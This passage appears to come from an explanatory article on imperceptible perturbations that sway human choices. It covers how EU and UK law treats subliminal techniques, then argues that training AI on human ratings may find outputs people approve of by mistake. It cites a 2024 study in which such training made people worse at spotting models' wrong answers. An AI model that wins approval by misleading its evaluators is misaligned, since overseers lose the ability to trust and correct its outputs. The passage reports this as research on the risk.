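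In February 2025, the European Commission published non-binding guidelines on how it interprets the Act's bans. Their examples of subliminal techniques include images flashed too quickly to be consciously noticed and images hidden inside other visual content. A perturbation could plausibly count as a hidden image.

The other conditions would be harder to meet. A two-point shift does not seem to appreciably impair anyone's ability to decide. In the example with a million people, 520,000 choose the favoured option, and no one could tell which 20,000 of them would have chosen differently. Because the Act also refers to groups, a regulator could point to the overall shift. It would still have to show significant harm, so a perturbation that made people buy a different brand of tea would probably be legal under this ban.

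Older EU rules on advertising are simpler and forbid subliminal techniques in television and on-demand advertising, whether or not the techniques work. In Britain, the Online Safety Act 2023 made it a crime to send flashing images to people with epilepsy intending to harm them. That offence is easier to define because the link between the image and the injury is well established.

### People as judges of AI output

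AI developers often train models to produce outputs that people rate highly. Some safety researchers argue that this training may find outputs that people approve of by mistake, much as an attack finds pictures that a network misclassifies. The perceptual experiments support one step of this argument by showing that a search against a model of human judgement can find inputs that push people's answers in a chosen direction, sometimes without their noticing. The push can be much stronger when the model shares more of the features people use. The experiments don't show how often training would find such inputs, or whether people who can take their time, consult others and check facts would be misled about a piece of text or code. More direct evidence comes from a 2024 experiment by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which training language models on human feedback made people worse at spotting the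 models' wrong answers.
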